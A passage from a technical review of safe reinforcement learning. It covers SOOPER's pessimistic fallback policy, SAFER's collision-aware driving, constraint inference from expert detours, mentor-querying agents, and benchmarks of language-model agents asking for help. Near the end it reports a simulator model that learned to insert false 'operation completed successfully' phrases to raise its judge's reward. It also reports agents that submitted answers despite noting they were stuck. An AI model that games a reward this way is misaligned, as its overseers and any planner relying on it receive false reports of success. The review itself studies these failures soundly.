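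ActSafe works in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, the agent ignores its task and follows whichever certified policy leads to the situations where its model's predictions are most uncertain, which enlarges the set of certified policies. It then pursues reward. A delivery robot might therefore explore for weeks before delivering anything. The proof covers an idealised version based on Gaussian processes. For the practical version, built on Dreamer, As and colleagues report significantly fewer violations than with rival methods.

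SOOPER removes the separate exploration stage. The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it starts with | During learning | Only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDreamer | Data from a random policy | No guarantee | A policy trained to respect the limit |
| ActSafe | A set of safe policies | Expected cost within the limit, but possibly very little reward | A nearly optimal policy |
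| SOOPER | One cautious policy | Expected cost within the limit, and a bound on the total reward lost | Convergence to the best policy within the limit |

### How SOOPER explores

The cautious policy may come from a simulator or from existing records. It can be slow or clumsy, but its expected cost must stay within the limit d. SOOPER also trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Their average serves as the best estimate, and the spread of their predictions, σ, measures epistemic uncertainty. Each episode then goes as follows:

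1. The exploring policy proposes an action.
2. SOOPER estimates, pessimistically, the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy.
3. If this estimate plus the cost so far is below d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over until the episode ends.
4. After the episode, SOOPER retrains the world model on all the data collected so far.
5. It improves the exploring policy in simulated episodes inside the model, and the next real episode begins.

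The pessimistic estimate in step 2 is

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ (c(sₜ, aₜ) + λ‖σ(sₜ, aₜ)‖)],

where the sum starts with action a in state s, the cautious policy chooses every later action, and the model's best estimate supplies the later states. The cost c is the predicted harm at each step. The term λ‖σ‖ adds a charge for ignorance, and ‖σ‖ combines the uncertainty about all the state variables into one number. The charge replaces a search through every plausible model for the worst one, which would take too much computation. At step t, the agent takes the proposed action only if

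(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d.

In the simulated episodes of step 5, the exploring policy earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states, although SOOPER counts uncertainty against an action when deciding whether it is safe to try. A simulated episode ends wherever the real agent would have to hand over control to the cautious policy, and the exploring policy then receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would go on to earn. The exploring policy therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can earn more by itself. When Wendl and colleagues removed these early endings, the agent continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

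### One decision by hand

Suppose a model car has a cost limit of 1 per episode, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 2. At step 2 it has incurred a discounted cost of 0.3 by brushing against a tyre. It can pass the next tyre on a wide line, which resembles earlier driving, or on a tight line it has never tried. For both lines, the learned model predicts a cost of 0 on this step, 0.2 on the next while the cautious policy brakes, and 0 after that. Uncertainty also falls to zero once the car has stopped.

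| | Wide line | Tight line |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty on this step | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Uncertainty on the next step | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Pessimistic cost Q | 0.66 | 1.23 |
| Total to compare with the limit | 0.83 | 1.30 |

For the wide line, Q = 2 × 0.15 + 0.9 × (0.2 + 2 × 0.10) = 0.66, and the total is 0.3 + 0.81 × 0.66 = 0.83. The car may take the wide line, but if it proposed the tight one, the cautious policy would take control. Without the penalty for uncertainty, both totals would be 0.45. If later drives near the tyre reduced the uncertainty on the tight line to 0.15 and 0.10, the car could take that line too. If the cost so far were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the wide line's total would be 1.13 and it would fail the test.

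### What the guarantees require

The safety proof works one step at a time. Before each action, the agent checks that it could take the action, switch to the cautious policy and still stay within the limit on average. If the check fails at the next step, the agent can still make the switch it has already allowed for. The cautious policy plays the same role as the return route in SafeMDP, except that it needs to limit further harm rather than lead the agent back.

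Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within d in every episode. They assume that

- random disturbances follow a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance;
- the dynamics, reward and cost change no faster than known Lipschitz constants allow;
- the dynamics have a norm below a known limit, and the true dynamics lie within the model's error bounds;
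- the cautious policy meets the cost limit under every model that is plausible at the start, and from any state it costs no more than the best permitted policy would.

The second guarantee concerns reward. Over N episodes, the total regret is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much the agent could learn about the dynamics from that many episodes. If Γ stayed constant, four times as many episodes would only double the bound, so the average loss per episode would shrink towards zero. Because of the power 7/2, this still holds only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), as it does for very smooth dynamics.

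Sublinear regret is impossible in general when traps exist, as the "Heaven or Hell" puzzle shows. SOOPER avoids this problem by using a safe policy and regular resets, the two kinds of help that Plaut and colleagues identified in earlier work. Wendl and colleagues leave open the problem of learning from one long run without resets.

As in other constrained Markov decision processes, the limit applies only to the average cost. Discounting weakens the limit further, because with γ = 0.99 a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

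The proof also requires a much larger λ than the 2 in the example. The formula is

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √k) · β/s,

where C̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a bound on the model's kernel, k is the number of state variables, β sets the width of the error bounds and s is the standard deviation of the random disturbances. With γ = 0.9, C̄ = 1, k = 4, β = 2 and s = 0.1, λ comes to 540. The wide line would then pass the test only if its uncertainty were about 190 times smaller. In the experiments, λ is a setting to choose, and lower values gave better performance. The experiments also use ensembles of neural networks, whose spread needn't satisfy the error bounds in the proof. And the proof needs a known limit on the norm, the number that Fiedler and colleagues could find no realistic way to calculate for SafeOpt.

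### Tests in simulation and on a model car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on simulated tasks in which a robot walks, a cart swings up a pole, or a vehicle steers around obstacles. They trained each cautious policy under slightly wrong physics, such as a pole of a different length, and then let SOOPER learn under the true physics. Across five random seeds, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout learning on every task. They judged this by the average over 128 runs of each policy, so individual runs may have exceeded the limit. Whenever a rival method also stayed within the limit, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more.

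SOOPER stayed within its limits when the researchers disturbed each action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although such disturbances violate the proof's assumption about noise. It also worked from camera images on the pole task.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Touching a tyre incurred a cost that rose with the car's kinetic energy, so a gentle touch used up little of the cost limit. The cautious policy came from a simulator. In five repetitions, the car learned to earn roughly twice as much reward as that policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout. When the cautious policy was instead trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car, the car again improved within the limit.

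A good cautious policy can help an agent learn as well as prevent harm. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. SOOPER and a rival method both started from a policy trained on the larger goal, but the rival's only fallback was to brake. Both methods stayed within the cost limit, but the rival learned more slowly. Agents that had a fallback but started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes.

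### How a learned model misleads its planner

All these methods depend on predictions several steps ahead, and small errors can grow with each step. Suppose a model misplaces a car by 1 centimetre per step, and each step also enlarges the existing error by 10%. The prediction is off by about 16 centimetres after 10 steps and by more than 11 metres after 50. The prediction can also start from a wrong estimate of the current state. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot whose memory loses track of an obstacle that has gone out of sight. The model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses it, and by the time the obstacle reappears the robot may be too close to stop.

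Planning makes such errors worse, even when the model's ratings are right on average. Suppose ten manoeuvres are each worth 10 points, and the model rates each at 12 or 8 with equal probability. The planner chooses the manoeuvre with the highest rating. The chance that at least one gets a 12 is 1,023 in 1,024, so the chosen manoeuvre is almost always overrated by 2 points.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a general version of this result, known as the optimiser's curse. Let e(a) be the model's rating of action a minus its true value, â the action the planner chooses and a* the best action. If the model is unbiased for every action separately, then on average e(â) is at least as large as the value lost by choosing â instead of a*. They also show that the loss is never more than

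e(â) − e(a*).

Only the errors on these two actions appear in the bound, so a model can be accurate almost everywhere and still cause a serious mistake. Reducing the error requires data on the actions the planner ranks highly, and in driving, some of those actions end in a crash.

SOOPER counteracts this by adding an uncertainty penalty to its cost estimate, which makes an action look more harmful when the model's predictions about it are uncertain. The penalty helps only if the networks disagree, so the planner can still choose an overrated action if they all make the same mistake.

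### Learning from other drivers' failures

Records of competent driving contain few failures, so Qu and colleagues collected some in the driving simulator CARLA before training their system, SAFER. They ran 13 partly trained versions of a driving agent, adding random disturbances to some of their actions, until something went wrong. They also briefly overrode an expert driving policy, for example by keeping the throttle open when it would have braked. They did this only when the expert could still stop in time afterwards.

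The partly trained drivers had 28,629 collisions in about 10 million steps, while the expert had 1,669 over the same number of steps. The full dataset covers more than 600 hours of simulated driving. For every state, it also records the action the expert would have taken and the expert's estimate of how good the state was. The world model can therefore learn what happens after a mistake, and a policy trained on the expert's actions can learn how to recover from it.

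When SAFER drives, it compares 270 short action sequences every tenth of a second. It predicts 1.6 seconds ahead for each one and scores it as

predicted return − 50 × average predicted probability of a collision.

The table shows how successive versions performed on 76 test routes. The driving score, which can be at most 1, combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic offences.

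| Version | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the expert without planning | 0.65 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Plans for predicted return | 0.62 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Adds the collision penalty | 0.70 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| Adds learning from its own driving | 0.77 | 20.6 | 8.8 |
| Retrained with more failures, many involving pedestrians | 0.80 | 16.0 | 5.5 |

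Planning with the learned model made no significant difference until the researchers added the collision penalty. In the fourth version, SAFER drove for another 28 simulated hours and learned from its own collisions as well as from the failures of others. The extra practice brought no improvement in the two towns where it hadn't practised.

The study has no version trained without the staged failures, so it doesn't directly measure how much they help. The last row is the closest comparison, but the retraining added 6.5 million steps of several kinds of data. Another result suggests that the data matter more than SAFER's planner. DreamerV3, trained on the same driving but without the expert's labels, scored 0.82 and hit only 1.1 pedestrians per 100 kilometres, though even that rate would be intolerable on a real road.

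The collision predictor is also subject to the optimiser's curse. In recorded crashes from the training data, it gave a collision a probability above 50% in at least 95% of cases from one second before impact. It raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions from safe driving. But when the final system crashed, the predictor had given such a warning about the chosen plan in only 4% of collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. The planner avoids plans that the predictor marks as dangerous, so the remaining crashes are mostly ones the predictor missed.

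### Inferring danger from what experts avoid

An agent can also learn about danger from records in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose a skilled robot operator loses 1 point per step and always takes a 14-step route around an empty-looking patch of floor, although the direct route takes only 10. If the operator tries to score as high as the rules allow, the direct route must break a rule.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use this reasoning to train a network that recognises forbidden states. Their method, CF-KKT, first learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's records. It then makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results, so nobody has to carry out the changed sequences. If a changed sequence would have earned more reward than the expert's, including the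 reward still obtainable from where it ends, the method treats that sequence as a violation.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the expert's route is the best permitted one, and some alternative earns more without breaking the rule. Following the alternative and then continuing in the best permitted way would give a permitted route better than the best one, which is impossible. So any alternative that earns more must break the rule in at least one step.

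CF-KKT also uses the mathematical conditions for a constrained optimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. If c is at most 0 in permitted states, they include

λ ≥ 0 and λ · c = 0,

where λ measures how strongly the rule holds the expert back from more reward. It can be positive only where the expert is right at the edge of what is allowed, so the places where the expert gives up reward help to locate that edge.

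In four simulated mazes, the forbidden area that CF-KKT inferred overlapped the true one by 0.71 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. The leading earlier method, ICSDICE, reached 0.43, although it also received records that could include violations. The researchers then trained simulated robots to respect the inferred rules. On five tasks, these robots broke the true rules 35% to 97% less often than robots trained with ICSDICE. In one task, which placed a four-legged robot in front of a blocked area, the reward rose slightly and violations fell from 82 to 15 steps per 1,000, which is still far too many if a single violation destroys the robot.

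The method assumes that the reward is known and that the expert is optimal, so an operator who takes a longer route out of habit would make a harmless area look forbidden. The method can also make the more dangerous error of missing a hazard, because experts reveal only the hazards that stand between them and a reward. If the operator never has a reason to go near a pit, the records contain no detour around it. The model's predictions are also least reliable away from the expert's routes, which is where the method needs them. The method may forbid a safe area if the model overrates a shortcut, or miss a real hazard if the model underrates one.

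### Working without a causal graph

SOOPER, SAFER and CF-KKT all need a model of what actions do, but none of them uses an explicit causal graph. SOOPER doesn't need one because it observes the full state and collects its own data, so confounding doesn't arise. A graph might still help with new combinations of actions, as it did for Madapathi's planner. When SOOPER encounters an unfamiliar combination, its networks' predictions should instead differ, which raises the estimated cost and may make it switch to the cautious policy.

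This protection fails when the networks all make the same wrong prediction, as they would about the relief valve if they were trained on the operators' logs without the pressure readings. SOOPER's proof excludes this case by assuming that the true dynamics lie within the model's error bounds.

Qu and colleagues found a similar problem with braking. Drivers brake hard when they see a hazard, so braking and collisions often occur close together in the records. A collision predictor trained on those records can learn to predict a higher risk when a driver brakes. But when the expert would have braked for a hazard, drivers who did brake crashed about half as often as those who didn't. The researchers therefore penalised the predictor during training whenever adding braking to an action sequence raised its estimate of the risk.

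This correction is a small piece of causal knowledge that people supplied by hand, and it doesn't always hold. In the team's second simulator, MetaDrive, the other cars replay recorded journeys and can't react, so a car that slows down may be hit from behind. Qu and colleagues didn't use the correction in MetaDrive while SAFER was learning from its own driving.

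## Asking a mentor in unfamiliar situations

Qu and colleagues built their knowledge about braking into the collision predictor during training. An agent can also get human knowledge while it acts by asking a mentor, which is a trusted person or policy that can choose an action for the agent or show it which one to take. The agent then doesn't have to test a dangerous action itself, but it has to recognise when it needs to ask.

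### Why the agent needs outside knowledge

In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, one untried action leads to lasting high reward and the other to lasting low reward. No learner can guarantee a good result by itself, because what it observes before choosing is the same whichever action is the good one. Better reasoning can't help, and a causal model helps only if it already covers the effects of these two actions.

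A mentor who knows which action leads to heaven removes the difficulty. The agent lets the mentor choose, and the mentor takes that action, so nobody has to find out what the other action does.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* turns this into an algorithm with a proof. In each round, Kosoy's agent either acts or delegates the choice to an advisor. The advisor may be clumsy but must meet two conditions. It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run reward still obtainable, and in every state it has at least a small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits, and works as follows:

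1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still in play. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters a trap.
3. If not, it delegates and learns from what the advisor does.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has become very small.

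Suppose the agent has two hypotheses: either heaven is on the left and the advisor always goes left, or heaven is on the right and the advisor always goes right. Each action fails the check under one hypothesis, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The advisor goes left, which eliminates the second hypothesis, so the agent doesn't need to ask again.

Kosoy proves that the average loss per step shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, while the number of delegations grows only as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). These factors are 0.1 and 10 for an agent that looks about 10,000 steps ahead (γ = 0.9999), and 0.01 and 100 for one that looks 100 million steps ahead. The agent can therefore eventually perform much better than its advisor. But both bounds contain a factor of N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, and this factor is 1,000 for 100 hypotheses. The proof also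 covers only finitely many hypotheses, states and actions.

### Mentee

Cohen, Catt and Hutter wanted an agent for environments that may never return to the same state, where it can't learn separately about each one. They had proved that exploring enough to become optimal ends in destruction or incapacity, so their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee assigns probabilities to all computable environments and to a set of possible mentor policies, which must include the real one. At each step it defers to the mentor with probability

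β = Σₘ Σₖ [1 / (m²(m + 1))] · min{1, (η/m) V(m, k)},

where m runs over all positive whole numbers and k from 0 to m − 1. V(m, k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor's control, and η sets how readily it defers. The weights add up to 1, so β can't exceed 1. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of 2 bits from a single step adds ½ × 0.1 × 2, or 10 percentage points, to the probability of deferring. The sum includes earlier estimates so that a stretch of m steps that looked informative at the start still has a reasonable chance of running to its end.

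With probability 1, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero, and in the limit the value of its policy is at least that of the mentor's policy from the same position. Mentee stops deferring because, like Inq, it has only a finite amount to learn. Its policy does at least as well as the mentor's because Mentee eventually predicts accurately what the mentor's policy would earn, and would switch to that policy if its own earned less.

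Neither guarantee rules out disaster. If Mentee wrecks itself, it still matches the mentor's performance, because the mentor could do no better from that state. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward as AIXI does, so it may take an untested action that it overrates. Cohen, Catt and Hutter claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe, and they acknowledge that poor generalisation could still destroy it when it is not exploring.

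They tested Mentee in the gridworld where their other agents had fallen into traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward on average than the mentor, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. It deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of steps. Mentee started with helpful knowledge, since it assumed that in each cell the mentor chose at random among some set of permitted moves.

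### How small risks add up

Calculating probabilities for every possible world quickly becomes unmanageable. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces this calculation with a measure of distance between situations. In each round, the agent sees a situation x and either acts or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent aims to maximise the product of the payoffs, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round.

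Small risks in each round lower a product much more than they lower an average. An agent that is 99.9% safe in every round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). For a 99% chance, its average risk per round must be about 1 in 100,000. Over a million rounds, the average risk per round must be about 1 in 100 million. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the agent's total risk beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the number of rounds T grows.

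The agent never observes the payoffs, since surviving a risky crossing doesn't reveal how risky it was. It learns only which actions the mentor takes, and it needs some way to apply them to new situations. The assumption that makes this possible is called local generalisation:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. Suppose the mentor shows a robot how to descend a 10-degree slope, and L is 0.002 per degree. On an 11-degree slope, copying that action changes the chance of survival by at most 0.002 compared with asking again. SafeOpt's Lipschitz constant limits how quickly safety itself changes from one setting to another, whereas this L limits how quickly the mentor's advice goes out of date. The agent doesn't need to know its value.

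Local generalisation alone isn't enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. They divide the range of situations into many narrow sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle of the section. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help the agent identify the safe action in the next.

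In an example with a million rounds, L = 1, and situations from 0 to 1 divided into 10,000 sections, an agent asks 1,000 questions. It asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections and has to guess in each of them. A wrong guess lowers its chance of surviving that round by at most 1 in 20,000, and by 1 in 40,000 on average. But the agent guesses wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

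The agent can avoid this result if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the policies in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than c metres" has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule brakes for a distant obstacle but not for a nearer one. In the impossibility proof, every section needs its own answer, so the VC dimension grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough only if the situations are also not too concentrated in any small region. This second condition is unnecessary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure of simplicity.

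To limit how often the agent is wrong, the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It asks the mentor at random times, lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently, and then picks a policy at random according to the weights. To limit how bad each error can be, it checks the action that this policy proposes before taking it. It finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks the mentor if that situation differs from the current one by more than a threshold.

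### Earning reward as well as surviving

An agent that only avoids catastrophe can be useless, and the 2024 paper left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in a world with traps and no resets. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues prove that it can. They compare the rewards the agent and the mentor would earn if each started from the same state and followed its own actions from there. An agent that enters hell when the mentor would have entered heaven earns almost a full point less than the mentor on every step, but it would still satisfy Mentee's guarantee.

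Local generalisation now applies to the outcomes of actions. If the agent in state s copies the action the mentor took in another state s′, the probability of any outcome differs by at most L‖s − s′‖ from its probability under the mentor's own action in s. The proof uses three reductions, so called because each turns one learning problem into an easier one. The numbers below are an example with a million steps.

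1. Start with a learner that predicts the mentor's action and receives the right answer after every prediction. Suppose it makes at most 20 mistakes in 100,000 predictions. If it instead receives answers on a random tenth of a million steps, it makes at most 200 mistakes on average.
2. Add the rule about asking in unfamiliar states. Each remaining mistake now happens close to a state where the mentor took the same action. If L is 0.1 and the distance threshold is 0.001, each mistake costs at most 0.0001, and all 200 together add at most 0.02 to the risk.
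3. Keep the same algorithm and consider reward. The shortfall is at most about T times the added risk, or 20,000 out of a possible million.

The third reduction works because the algorithm never observes the payoffs, so its bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. Plaut and colleagues choose a payoff function that treats reaching worse states than the mentor would as the catastrophe. They split the lost reward into the loss from being in worse states and the loss from choosing worse actions there, and bound each separately.

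Total regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question go to zero. According to the paper, this is the first such guarantee for a world with irreversible errors and infinitely many states.

### The price of the guarantee

Apart from constants and some smaller factors, both bounds grow as

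T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. This is always less than T, but for large n only barely.

| Dimensions n | Bound after 1 million steps | Steps until the bound is 10% of T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 10 | about 530,000 | 10²² |
| 100 | about 930,000 | 10²⁰² |

With ten dimensions, then, the mentor might have to answer on more than half of the first million steps. The regret bound also includes a factor of d log T, where d is the dimension of the policy class. Even when d is 1, that factor is about 14 here, which pushes the bound above a million, the largest possible loss, so the theorem gives no guarantee for this agent over the first million steps.

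These are worst-case bounds, and a real agent may need far fewer questions. The bounds are high because the agent must ask about enough states that every other state is close to one of them. With a threshold of 0.001, covering a line of length 1 takes about 1,000 questions per action, but covering a cube takes about a billion. Irreversibility doesn't seem to be the cause, because Ortner and Ryabko's earlier bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent, even though it assumes that all errors are recoverable. Plaut and colleagues suggest that existing records could replace many of the questions, and they say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

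### What the mentor and the distance must provide

The theorem measures the agent against its mentor, so the guarantee is worthless if the mentor is bad. An agent that exactly matches a mentor with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per round has the same 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. The 2024 paper says high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. The mentor must also answer every question before the agent has to act. SOOPER's fallback policy runs on the robot and can take over immediately, but a human supervisor may be busy or asleep.

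The assumption about distance is harder to check. The agent must be able to calculate exactly how far the current state is from the nearest relevant one. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has. In their example of spots on an X-ray, if the risk of cancer rises abruptly at 3 mm, a good description of the state must place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The agent doesn't have to construct that description, but the distances it calculates must agree with that description.

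An agent that asks for help only in unfamiliar states misses hazards that look familiar. Suppose a tank has a relief valve, and the mentor can read the tank's pressure but the agent can't. The mentor opens the valve when the pressure is low. Later the agent sees an identical panel while the pressure is high. It measures zero distance between the two states, so it opens the valve without asking. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the agent observes the full state, but an agent with a missing sensor can't tell that the assumption is false.

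### When trained agents ask

Experiments with trained agents show the same weakness. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, and the agent learned to run right. In the test levels the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The researchers let the agent ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, what to do next.

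At first, the agent asked when it was unsure what to do, with uncertainty measured in five ways from the probabilities it gave to its possible actions. With each measure, it earned more reward than if it never asked. But it asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking when a detector flagged an unusual image worked slightly better, and better still when the detector used the agent's internal representation of the image. Asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, clearly beat the five uncertainty measures and roughly equalled the best detector, and at least some of the random questions came early enough to prevent mistakes.

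To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. One received the raw image and asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the original agent's internal representation and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin in view and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. The original agent's representation probably contained nothing about the coin, because running right had been enough to earn the reward. A level with a misplaced coin would therefore count as familiar under a distance calculated from that representation. The same could happen with a hazard that didn't affect the reward in training. Missing a coin does no damage, so the experiment measures only lost reward.

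Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) found similar results in a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They tested 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. The agents had no contact with the expert during training. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did better than the detector of unusual states in 10 of the 19 environments. In many of the harder environments, all the methods did far worse than a system trained with access to the expert and the test conditions. Most of that gap arose because the rules were simple, such as "ask if confidence is below a threshold".

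Language-model agents can ask in words, but they often fail to. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could get each piece back by asking a specific question. The table shows how often a model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

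| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, must ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |

The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude sometimes noticed, wrote that it was stuck, and submitted an answer anyway. All four models have more capable successors, which may do better.

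Most of the gaps became visible only once the agent had started work. On the database tasks, Claude asked for 61% of the missing pieces when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the task description. Looking at a database is harmless, but in other settings an agent might discover it needs help only after doing something dangerous.

Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve an agent's judgement about when to ask. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model 0.3 points for each useful question, took away 0.1 for each useless one, and added a bonus for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it probably learned something general about recognising what it couldn't work out for itself. *Self-Regulation and Requesting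 Interventions* (2025) trains a separate helper to decide when an agent needs an intervention. In one example, the agent kept searching the same room for a stuffed toy, and two well-timed interventions were enough for it to finish the task. The helper did better when it was trained on all the states the researchers had collected, rather than only those along the best routes.

### Would a causal notion of similarity help?

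An ordinary distance measure counts every difference between two states, including differences that don't affect what an action will do. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) gives an example with two variables, X and Z, where Z has no effect on the reward but is correlated with it in the training data. Two ordinary agents learned to rely on Z and were misled when the researchers set its value from outside. An agent with a causal model learned that Z was irrelevant. Neither ordinary agent had a mentor, but an agent that had one and used both variables to measure its distance from past states would have asked for help whenever Z took an unusual value, even though nothing important had changed.

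A causal measure would compare states only by the variables that affect the result of the proposed action, which could greatly reduce the number of questions. If two of ten variables determined both the outcome and the mentor's choice, the bound for a million steps would fall from about 530,000 questions to 100,000.

An agent could ask its mentor even fewer questions by judging familiarity one mechanism at a time, much as Madapathi's causal model predicted the effects of new pairs of actions. Ten variables with ten possible levels each have 10 billion possible states. If each variable has two causes, the agent has only 100 combinations of causes to learn per variable, or 1,000 in all, and it would ask only when it met a new combination. It could also notice a single dangerous reading among 100 ordinary ones, even though that reading would hardly change the state's overall distance from familiar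 states.

The graph would have to be right, though. If it omitted the arrow from the slowed pump to the burst pipe, the agent would consider both the pump and the valve familiar and would not ask before using them together.

The closest existing test is the imitation method of de Haan and colleagues. It gives each recorded state X the score

D(X) = E[KL(π_G(X) ‖ π_mix(X))],

the average difference between the policy under one explanation G and the mixture of all the policies, and it asks the expert about the states with the highest scores. These questions identify what causes the expert's actions and don't check whether a proposed action is safe. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* offers another possible signal, since an agent that keeps probabilities over possible shifts could ask when it can't tell which one has happened.

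None of these studies compares a causal measure with an ordinary distance for deciding when to ask the mentor, or counts the accidents that each would prevent. A causal measure would also need a representation that includes the hazard. The CoinRun agent's internal state apparently did not represent the coin, so a causal graph built on that state would have omitted it too.

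## Language-model agents that predict consequences before acting

An agent that can predict what its actions will do needs a mentor less. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, argues that almost none of today's agents can do this. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly dangerous.

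LeCun wants agents to plan with world models. He considers large language models a dead end and thinks world models must learn from images, video, audio and scientific data. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to pursue this approach, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

His remark combines a claim about what language models can do with a claim about how people build agents. An ordinary language-model agent reads the session so far and writes its next command, and no part of the program has to predict what that command will do. But the underlying model might still predict the result well if asked.

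### Language models as simulators

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tests this kind of prediction for software, using language models trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions between agents and computers. Given the session so far and the agent's next command, the model writes what the computer would return. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model predicts that the computer will run out of memory and writes the error message. The training covers seven kinds of environment, including command lines, web search, phones and desktop computers.

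The accuracy test used 2,170 steps from real sessions, and another language model compared each prediction with the computer's actual response. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71 out of 100, compared with 54.74 for the same model without the special training. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, did about as well, scoring 58.25. Language models can therefore predict what their actions do in software, so LeCun's claim is too strong if it means that they can't.

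The predictions were still far from reliable. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities the judge scored. The best score on web search was 37.82, compared with 68.49 on software engineering, because a simulator can't predict the current content of a changing website.

During training, the model also learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions, because they raised the judge's scores, which served as the reward. A planner that relied on this model would have received false reports of success. The Qwen Team reduced the problem with stricter judging and programs that checked some predictions exactly.

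The team mainly uses the simulator to train other agents, which can practise irreversible operations in it without doing damage. Those agents don't need to consult the simulator when they act. Whether agents use predictions well when deciding what to do is a separate question.

### An accurate simulator that agents rarely use

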